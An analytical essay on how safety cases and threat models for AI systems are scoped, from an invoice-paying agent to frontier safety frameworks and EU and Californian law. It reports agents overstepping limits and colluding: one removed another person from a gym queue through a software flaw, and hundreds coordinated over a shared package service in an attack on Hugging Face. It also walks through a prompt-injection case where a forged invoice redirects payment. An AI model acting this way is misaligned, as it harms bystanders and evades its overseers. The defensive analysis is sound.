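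In a safety case, the same limits appear in the description of the system, its users and its expected improvements. The DeepMind review shows how easily readers can miss them in prose, since a phrase like "internal deployment" can seem complete even though it doesn't specify who the users are. Such omissions are harder to make in a formal model, because a verifier can't begin until the components are defined. But a safety case can describe in prose a danger that nobody knows how to formalise. A developer can usefully combine the two methods, with proofs where they are possible and a safety case to argue that the world model and specification match the real deployment.

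Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to remove the environment from the claim. The top level of their world-model scale has no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds. The payment gate's rule comes close to this because the gate sends nothing above €10,000, whatever the model writes and whatever suppliers do. The guarantee can be this general only because it covers the gate's output and not the consequences. To determine whether anyone suffers a loss, the company needs facts about suppliers, managers and banks, and its claim is again limited by what it assumes about them.

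Both methods still have limits of scope. A safety case is limited by its scope statement and its list of unacceptable outcomes, and Guaranteed Safe AI is limited by its world model and specification. Placing the limits there is useful because reviewers know where to look. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over producing and checking proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that help people audit these by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

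Those parts also need attention after the review, because the company may later change who can edit the supplier list. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to watch for such changes and revoke a certification when its argument no longer applies.

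## Limiting a threat model to one type of system

The invoice company could use "the AI system" to mean the language model, the agent built around the model, the online service that runs the model, or all the software and staff involved in paying suppliers. Each faces different threats. Developers often don't make clear which they mean. DeepMind, for example, named Gemini 2.5 Pro in its safety case without saying whether that included tools and memory.

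### One email at four boundaries

Suppose a fraudster emails the company a forged invoice with a hidden instruction for the model, saying that a supplier has changed banks and that payments should go to a new account.

An assessor who examines only the model will fail it if it gives the new account number as the place to pay. If the assessor also examines the model's tools and guards, they will find that the same output does no damage, because the payment gate refuses any account not on the list.

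If the assessment also covers the provider's computers, the assessor has to ask who else can read the invoice while the provider processes it, and whether the provider is running the model the assessor tested.

The widest system boundary includes the company's staff. The hijacked model sends a finance clerk a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The clerk updates the list, and the gate sends €9,000 to the fraudster. The agent's certificate is still true because the money went to a listed account and only finance staff edited the list.

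| Boundary | Threats that enter | Assumptions that leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Poisoned training data, altered model files, text that makes the model write something false | None yet |
| Model with tools and guards | Flaws in the gate, stolen bank credentials, tools with more authority than the task needs | Something outside the model limits what its output can do |
| Hosted service | Other customers on the same machines, a provider that reads invoices, swaps the model or inflates the bill | The provider runs the tested model and keeps the company's data private |
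| Company | Staff who believe a false message, a dishonest clerk, suppliers who deliver nothing | Finance staff keep the supplier list correct |

If widening the boundary requires the assessor to show that an assumption holds, the threat model no longer needs to assume it. The threat model can also drop a threat, such as the unlisted account number, once the assessor has verified the gate.

These boundaries nest because the company drew them around its own agent. A provider that certifies its service for thousands of customers would put its servers inside the boundary and each customer's payment gate outside, so its threat model would exclude threats to payments. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call the assurance boundary "relative" for a similar reason, since a model and its controls can be the whole system in one assessment and a single component in the next.

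### A scan of the model files

Software can do much of the checking when a threat model is narrow. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) presents AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), a framework from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that inspects a language model's files and runs a limited set of tests on the model in isolation.

The AIRS team began with an inventory of everything that went into a model, like the component lists that software suppliers provide. When they tried it on the laboratory's own AI platform, many entries depended on unpublished or unverifiable information. The inventory also didn't show how components might combine into a vulnerability. AIRS therefore starts from known threats and covers only those a scanner can check, such as hidden code that runs when a computer loads the model, silent changes to the weights, and backdoors triggered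 by a particular phrase.

In a demonstration on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the scanner accepted an intact file, blocked one in a format that can carry executable code, and rejected one with a single changed byte. Tests of the running model gave much weaker evidence. A probe for contaminated data scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.512 in the control, and the trial had only 30 items. Nathanson and colleagues recommend such probes for triage and for spotting changes between versions, but not for deciding whether to accept a model.

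The AIRS paper states that AIRS doesn't cover tools, connections to other software, document stores, agents or most of the deployment, and that it "under-approximates end-to-end risk". For the invoice company, a clean scan would be good evidence that nobody had altered the model file since its publisher released it. But the scan would give the same result whether the agent had a payment gate or the password to the company's bank account.

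### Models sold as a service

A company that rents its model over the internet can't scan the files, because it never receives them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, study the threats in this arrangement. They divide it into five layers:

1. **Model supply:** the training data, the model and any versions that customers have fine-tuned.
2. **Inference runtime:** the software that processes many customers' requests on shared machines.
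3. **Interface:** the gateway that identifies callers, returns answers and charges for them.
4. **Context assembly:** the customer's own software, which combines instructions, emails and documents into a prompt and may run an agent.
5. **Output:** the answers people read and the actions that tools carry out.

They also identify five trust boundaries, which are lines between parties that have reason to distrust each other. The first four separate the customer from the interface, one customer from another, the customer from the provider, and the provider from its own suppliers. The fifth is within the prompt and separates the developer's instructions, the user's request and text from third parties. Current models have no mechanism to enforce it, because all three arrive as one sequence of text. The fraudster's email exploits this weakness.

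Six kinds of adversary can cross these lines: a user who sends queries, a customer who fine-tunes the model, someone who plants text for the model to read, an observer who measures timing or network traffic, a dishonest provider or reseller, and a supplier of tampered data or software.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies from 2020 to 2026 to see which threats researchers examine. They found the studies by searching four databases, screening the results and following citations. Of these studies, 52 describe attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 propose defences. One researcher classified every study by layer, adversary and security goal. A second independently classified 30 of them, and the two agreed well on most questions. They agreed least on whether a defence had been tested against attacks designed to beat it.

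| Security goal | Studies (of 120) | A failure at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity | 53 | A hidden instruction changes the payee |
| User and data confidentiality | 46 | Another customer works out what an invoice says |
| Model and application confidentiality | 25 | A competitor extracts the agent's instructions |
| Service integrity | 7 | The provider substitutes a cheaper model |
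| Availability and cost | 5 | An email makes the model generate thousands of useless words |
| Accountability and provenance | 5 | Nobody can establish which model wrote a message |

Some studies address more than one goal. The last three goals together appear in only 16 studies (13.3%), and none of the 50 defences protects availability or cost. The real imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behavioural integrity but tried to find every study on the other goals. They also warn that the collection is incomplete, especially for recent work.

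The number of papers on a threat doesn't measure its danger, but the neglected threats do occur. An audit in mid-2024, which the study cites, compared commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with the original weights. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of the original weights. Another audit, from late 2024, found that seven of 17 providers let different users share a cache of recent prompts. Cached prompts get faster responses, so an attacker can use response times to test guesses about what another user has sent. An assessor who built a threat list from the published literature would probably include prompt injection but could easily miss both of these problems.

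Even if the company thinks of them, it may be unable to act. Twenty of the defences protect against the provider, but customers can deploy only six of these without the provider's help. The strongest kinds, which rely on cryptography or special hardware, all need the provider's cooperation.

### Why defences do not simply add up

The research areas in this collection assume different adversaries. Work on encrypted inference, which lets a provider run a model without seeing the customer's data, assumes a curious provider. Research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, assumes a malicious user and an honest provider. Prompt injection research assumes a benign user and a malicious third party, and research on model theft assumes a malicious user with the provider as the victim.

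Suppose the company installs defence D₁ against prompt injection and defence D₂ against jailbreaks. In the notation of assume-guarantee reasoning, it has

System D₁ prevents hidden text from redirecting the agent, provided the user is honest, while system D₂ prevents users from making the model break its rules if the provider is honest.

The company has both properties only if both assumptions hold and neither defence disrupts the other. The two protections together don't cover a dishonest employee who plants a hostile email and then asks the agent to act on it, although a product description that lists them side by side would suggest that they do. D₁'s guarantee depends on the employee's request being trustworthy, so it lapses in this case, and the employee has to defeat only D₂. Each added defence brings a new property but can also bring a new assumption, and the combined guarantee applies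 only when all the assumptions hold.

A protection at one layer can also fail because of another layer. Differential privacy, for example, puts a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one training record. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that a limit proved for the model does not hold for the whole system if an output filter or the removal of duplicate training data leaks the same information. Only seven of the 120 studies they reviewed span more than one layer, and none tests how protections at different layers work together.

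There is more evidence about defences that change the model itself. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after a defence, each time on a risk that the defence did not target. In 77.1% of the 166 comparisons, the risk changed by a statistically significant amount, usually for the worse.

In a later experiment, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Defenses at Odds*) applied pairs of defences in sequence to six open-weight models. They used six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, and tested every ordered pair with different aims. In 57 of the 144 combinations of model and pair, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the protection from the first. After one method of safety training, a small Llama model gave harmful responses to 46.7% of a set of difficult prompts. A privacy defence that makes the model forget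 certain data then raised the rate to 51.0%. After a different method of safety training, the same privacy defence lowered the rate from 29.5% to 25.9%.

Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some small changes may be due to chance, and 57 in 144 is not an estimate of how often conflicts occur in general. The largest models had about eight billion parameters. Still, the results give little support for assuming that separately measured benefits add up, and they suggest that an assessor should test the protections in the combination and order the developer uses.

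### Operating conditions

A threat model can also limit the conditions in which a system works. Makers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain. The standard definition, given in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include road type, weather, time of day and traffic. The standards body ASAM gives the example of a motorway system designed only for four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

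The idea now matters for international regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and that the rules use a safety-case approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft, reports that the draft would require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain and monitor their vehicles in service.

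No description can mention every condition, so it needs a rule for what it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two options in an ASAM standard. A restrictive definition leaves unspecified conditions outside the domain, and a permissive one includes them. If the motorway system's description doesn't mention smoke, the manufacturer is committed to handling smoke only under a permissive definition. A restrictive definition is better for a certificate because the claim then can't cover a condition that nobody considered.

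A vehicle whose domain excludes smoke may still drive into it. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the manufacturer must then show that the vehicle can measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its domain, and carry out a manoeuvre, such as stopping safely, that leaves it in a state of minimal risk. Excluding smoke therefore creates a new safety requirement to detect it.

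The invoice company could restrict its agent to PDF invoices in English or French, in euros, from senders on the supplier list. Ordinary software can check most of these conditions and send anything that fails them to a person. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes such domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones like Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A similarly short list of conditions is hard to imagine for a general-purpose agent.

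### A certificate for automatic braking

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage certificate that puts numbers on such limits. In the first stage, a public authority sets two values:

- **δ, the acceptable failure rate,** is the highest probability of failure that the authority will tolerate. They compare this to a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some accidents.
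- **ε, the perturbation range,** defines how far the input may vary while the system must keep giving the right answer.

Their example is an automatic emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. They borrow δ from aviation, one failure in a billion operating hours, and let ε cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. If ωᵢ is how often the vehicle meets disturbance i, the risks have to fit within a single budget:

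> Σ ωᵢ · Pr(failure | disturbance i) ≤ δ.

In the second stage, the developer tests the network without needing to see inside it:

1. Select n pedestrian images that the network already classifies correctly.
2. Create many random variations of each image within ε, and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and use it to calculate the probability of a misclassification.
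4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no more than δ.

The braking example is a worked illustration, and Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for it. Their target also looks out of reach with this method. At 99% confidence, the formula they use for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

> margin = √(ln 100 / 2n).

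Even if the average failure rate were zero, reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. A tighter formula for tests with no failures would still require 4.6 billion images. The units would also need converting, since the target is a rate per hour and the test measures failures per image. With a target of one failure in a thousand images, Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.3 million images, which is feasible.

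Suppose a network did pass. The certificate would have different implications in different situations:

| Situation | What the pass implies |
|---|---|
| Glare within ε, in images like those tested | The average probability of misclassification is at most δ, with 99% confidence |
| One particular pedestrian at an unusual angle | No individual guarantee, because a low average can hide a rare weakness |
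| A pedestrian whom the network misses on a clear day | Nothing, because the test starts with images that the network gets right |
| Heavy snow, which ε does not include | Nothing, so the vehicle needs a separate monitor and a safe fallback |
| A pattern that someone designed to fool the camera | Nothing, because the test uses random disturbances |
| A correct detection followed by brake failure | Nothing, because the test covers only the network |

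The restriction to correctly classified images is the easiest to overlook. A network that missed one pedestrian in 200 in perfect conditions could still pass, so the authority would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

The procedure also gives developers a reason to shrink ε. When the scores do not follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow the range until they do, as long as the certificate marks the rest as uncertified. This is honest, but the scope then depends partly on what suits the statistics, and drivers will meet glare of every strength. The problem is worse for language models, whose scores often fail the normality check when the test introduces random typing errors. An authority could protect against this by setting a minimum ε in advance, based on records of real driving, and refusing to certify anything narrower.

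### What should reopen an assessment

Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates the system or the operating domain changes. For an agent, "materially" needs a definition, because a change that looks minor to an engineer can invalidate the claim. The assessor could list in the certificate the changes that require a new one and the part of the claim that each affects.

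| Change | What it can invalidate | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assumption that the agent has no other way to pay | Everything the tool's account can do |
| Memory between tasks | Tests that began each task with a blank record | Whether a hostile email can influence later payments |
| Model update | Evidence about the accuracy of summaries | The model's behaviour, with all its defences in place |
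| Another agent | The assumption that only known people and software affect the system | Shared files, mailboxes, databases and permissions |

A new tool may give an agent more authority than the tool's description suggests. Lu and Bengio recount a case from ABC News in which an Australian user asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, an option the normal user interface did not offer. An assessor therefore has to examine what the other company's software will accept, which can change without any action by the agent's owner.

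Memory lets an attack work for longer. Without memory, a hidden instruction in a March email affects only the task in which the model reads that email. If the agent keeps notes about suppliers, the instruction could still be in those notes in June, long after a two-week test has ended.

A model update does not invalidate the payment gate's certificate, which never depended on the model, but the assessor has to collect new evidence that managers can trust the agent's summaries. If a provider hosts the model, the company may not know about an update. Zhou and colleagues found only one defence that lets customers check by themselves which model a service is running. It compares samples of the service's answers with answers from a reference copy, and it detected various kinds of alteration with a median probability of 77.4%. A closed model has no public reference copy, so the customer can only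 compare new answers with old ones.

Other agents can undermine an assessment even when nothing about the assessed agent has changed. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, the agents were supposed to work independently. Lu and Bengio describe how the agents instead used a shared service for installing software as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed this behaviour, because there would have been no messages from other agents.

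The invoice company could face a much simpler version if its purchasing department installed an agent that reads suppliers' emails and automatically updates their bank details. The payment gate and the invoice agent would be unchanged since the assessment, but a stranger's email could now change the list the gate relies on.

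## Limiting a threat model to certain kinds of harm

An assessor can also narrow a threat model by deciding which harms count. If the invoice company examines only losses above €50,000 from a single incident, it can study those carefully. But the assessment then excludes a year of small overpayments and the harm to the joinery firm that missed its payroll.

Developers of the most capable AI models limit their threat models to certain kinds of harm in frontier safety frameworks. These company policies name the catastrophic dangers a developer tests for, the capability level at which each becomes serious, and what the developer will do when a model reaches that level. Twelve companies published such a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Lawmakers also limit the kinds of harm covered when they define the risks these policies must address.

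### The domains that three developers cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first limits its scope by the scale of harm. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then tracks three areas of capability that could lead to harm of that size, and sets two thresholds for each.

| Tracked area | High | Critical |
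|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself using laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
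| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

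OpenAI studies five more areas as "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. Four concern a model that escapes control or misleads its testers: working for long periods without human direction, underperforming on tests, replicating itself, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can study fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI used to track persuasion, but it is now neither a tracked category nor a research category.

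Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeatedly, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. hugobowne's online summary of version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated AI research, autonomy and cyber risks. The threshold for automated AI research is compressing two years of progress into one year.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes this method from the February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind was the only one of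 the twelve companies to cover all four domains their study suggested.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical, with nuclear and radiological under research | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Four research categories | Misaligned models and autonomy | A model's reasoning about how to gain power or avoid oversight |
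| Manipulation | Not in this framework | Not on the summary's list | Yes |
| Reason given for leaving manipulation out | It does not fit the selection criteria | In 2025, too little understanding of the capability | Does not apply |

The rows overlap because they mix harms (a biological attack), capabilities (speeding up AI research) and causes (misalignment), so the number of domains is a poor measure of coverage. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as the two main ways a tracked harm could happen. It requires safeguards against misalignment once a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use. A misaligned model that attacks a power grid is therefore within OpenAI's threat model, even though misalignment is not one of its three tracked areas.

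### Revisions since the summer of 2026

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

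Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, still under the April 2025 framework, and described the safeguards the company would require. The nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 list seems to have still applied in early November.

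The changes OpenAI has described mostly concern safeguards, such as stronger isolation and wider monitoring during training. They could make the company much better at controlling the dangers it already tracks without expanding the list of dangers it tracks.

### Five criteria, applied to persuasion

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
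2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model within the area leads to harm on the scale OpenAI has defined.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

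OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It moved persuasion to its other policies, which prohibit political manipulation, and to its investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

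Persuasion probably meets the first criterion. During an epidemic, a model could hold personal conversations with millions of people and cause thousands of deaths by convincing many of them to refuse a vaccine.

The same example might also count as severe. A campaign that changed the result of an election would not count as severe unless it led to deaths or economic losses on the required scale, because OpenAI's definition has no measure of damage to a political system.

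Whether persuasion is net new depends on who is doing it. Suppose a campaign needs an hour's conversation with each of a million people. In 2021 that would have taken 500 people working full time for a year, at 2,000 hours each, and cost €20 million at €20 an hour. A government could have paid for that, but five activists could not. If a model lets the activists do it for a few thousand euros, the campaign is new for that actor at that cost, which is enough to count as net new under OpenAI's wording.

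The last criterion gives a less clear answer. People can correct a false belief, and trust in public institutions can erode gradually rather than instantly. But a correction comes too late for people who have already died because of the false belief, and few countries would rerun an election because a chatbot had influenced voters.

The best reason to leave persuasion out is that its harm is hard to measure. Researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but the result is little help in predicting how many people a real campaign would reach, whether opponents would answer it, or whether anyone would act differently. A threshold of "changes the minds of 20% of participants" would not correspond closely to the potential for thousands of deaths.

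OpenAI could therefore defend its decision to exclude persuasion, but it did not explain which of its criteria persuasion fails to meet. Stelling and colleagues criticize both OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for including a risk but not applying them to the categories they exclude.

OpenAI seems to have been more lenient with self-improvement than with persuasion, adding it to the tracked list in the same revision. It described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration whose harmful consequences would be hard to predict. That path to mass harm is at least as indirect as the path from persuasion. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because it can observe AI research in-house and compare a month's progress with progress in 2024.

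The criteria also combine the severity of a danger with how well current tests can measure it, though a danger can be severe even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI's research categories partly solve this problem by giving some attention to poorly measured dangers. But OpenAI did not include persuasion in those categories either, so this framework does not require it to develop the missing tests.

The five criteria remain in the framework, but OpenAI has brought manipulation back in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The document has tables with three tiers of capability for the first three but not for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than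 testing before it.

In announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The framework's safeguards may do so, but the legal document covers more kinds of harm and much smaller harms. The legal document's definition of systemic risk includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas severe harm in the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

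### Anthropic's promise about unevaluated threats

Anthropic once committed to making a "compelling case" that it was not leaving any threat model with substantial risk unevaluated, according to the March 2025 version of its policy as quoted by Collman and colleagues. This was a much stronger commitment than publishing a list. In the same version, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough.

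Collman and colleagues consider persuasion an obvious counterexample to the promise. Anthropic could have justified excluding persuasion by arguing that the chance of it causing a catastrophe was below some stated figure. Limited understanding does not support a low figure, and if anything it widens the range of reasonable estimates.

Anthropic could defend itself by pointing to the wording of the promise. The promise was part of a procedure carried out for each capability threshold, so it might have meant only that, for a threshold such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic had considered every important route to a biological attack. Persuasion would then matter only if it was one of those routes. This reading makes the promise achievable but much less reassuring, because a company could keep it for every threshold and still have too few thresholds.

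Even the broader reading can miss a substantial combined risk. If a developer leaves out 100 threat models, each with a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, none is substantial alone, but together their risk could be as high as 5%. Collman and colleagues therefore argue that the promise should cover the combined risk of everything left out, including threats nobody has thought of.

The promise was tied to a system that Anthropic has since replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In the last of these versions, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

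Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, citing the benefits and shortcomings it had found in more than two years of using the policy. The new structure consists of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and published Risk Reports. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

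No section heading in the new policy mentions mapping threat models. A successor to the old promise would most naturally appear in the section on what a Risk Report must contain, so that section and the reports themselves are the places to check whether Anthropic still accepts this burden of proof. An argument that no important threats are missing would be more useful in a published report than in an internal procedure, because outsiders could point out any that were missed.

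Anthropic also strengthened outside review in April 2026. According to the company's changelog, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Those reviewers could ask why the list of threats omits persuasion, if their instructions let them question the list as well as the analysis of each threat.

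### Catastrophic risk in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, whose safety chapter specifies four systemic risks that they must always assess:

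- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs.

This list is a minimum, and signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models could create. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly combines four primary categories with a further search for risks specific to each model.

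California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
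- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

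The first exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and it sensibly spares a developer from responsibility when its model repeats a chemistry textbook. Its effect is less certain when a model compiles facts from fifty obscure papers into instructions, because every fact was public but similar instructions may not have been available anywhere.

A few invented cases show how much the definitions differ. The last column applies OpenAI's definition of severe harm and its tracked areas.

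| Event | EU code | SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years, AI-written propaganda changes an election result | Included as harmful manipulation | Not included, since it involves none of the listed conduct | Not included |
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property | Included as cyber offence | Included | Tracked area, but the harm is too small |
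| A criminal directs the same attack step by step | Included as cyber offence | Probably not included, because a person supervised the conduct | Tracked area, but the harm is too small |
| A medical chatbot's bad advice kills 5,000 people one at a time | Possibly included as a further systemic risk | Not included, since there was no single incident | Large enough, but outside the tracked areas |

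SB 53 is easier to apply because a lawyer can count deaths and add up damage. The European definition is less certain but can include slow harms and harms that nobody foresaw when officials wrote the code. It also leaves the developer to decide whether a further risk is systemic.

Companies can also change a legal threshold when they restate it. OpenAI's document for regulators refers to "50 fatalities", while the statute also counts serious injuries. An industrial accident that killed ten people and badly injured sixty would exceed the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its figures as examples within a broader definition, so it may well assess such an accident, but a reader who relied on its document would misunderstand the legal test.

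Both jurisdictions rely on the developers' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. These fines encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

### How the frameworks scored on identifying risks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

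The median score for risk identification was 16%.

| Company | Risk identification score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Lowest scores (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 7% |
| Best score for each criterion, combined | 47% |

Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four risk domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining why they had excluded other domains. Cohere did explain why it left out nuclear risks and self-replication, saying that studies of their likelihood were immature and often lacked clear threat models. Much like OpenAI's measurability criterion, this reason concerns the state of the research rather than how dangerous the risks are.

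No company scored above 10% for finding risks it did not already know about. Amazon and G42 said adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging" ones, but none described a process for discovering new categories of risk. Meta scored highest for modelling known risks, at 41%, because it published threat scenarios and described the steps that could lead to each catastrophe. No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

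These figures measure written commitments, so a company with good internal practices would score badly if its policy were brief, and a company would score well for a detailed policy that it ignored. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

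The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a score of 16% does not mean that developers overlook 84% of the danger. The combined score of 47% is more useful because it shows what companies could achieve by copying practices others have already adopted. Copying would hardly help with unknown risks, since no company had a good practice for them.

### The case for a short list

A short list of harms lets a developer study each one in depth. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts in the field design the tests, and OpenAI may add laboratory studies or outside evaluations. If a developer has 120 days of expert time for each model, it can spend 40 days on each of three domains but only six on each of twenty, which may be too few to learn anything about a biological threat.

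Limiting a threat model to narrow domains also lets a company set thresholds that trigger action. After deciding on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. These measures were expensive, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company is unlikely to accept such costs over a general concern that a model might be bad for society.

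OpenAI also says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. It addresses many lesser harms through other policies. OpenAI may therefore still address a harm that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, but it has not promised to test for that harm before release or to withhold the model if the results are bad.

These are good reasons to assess a few dangers thoroughly, but they do not justify calling the result an assessment of catastrophic risk in general.

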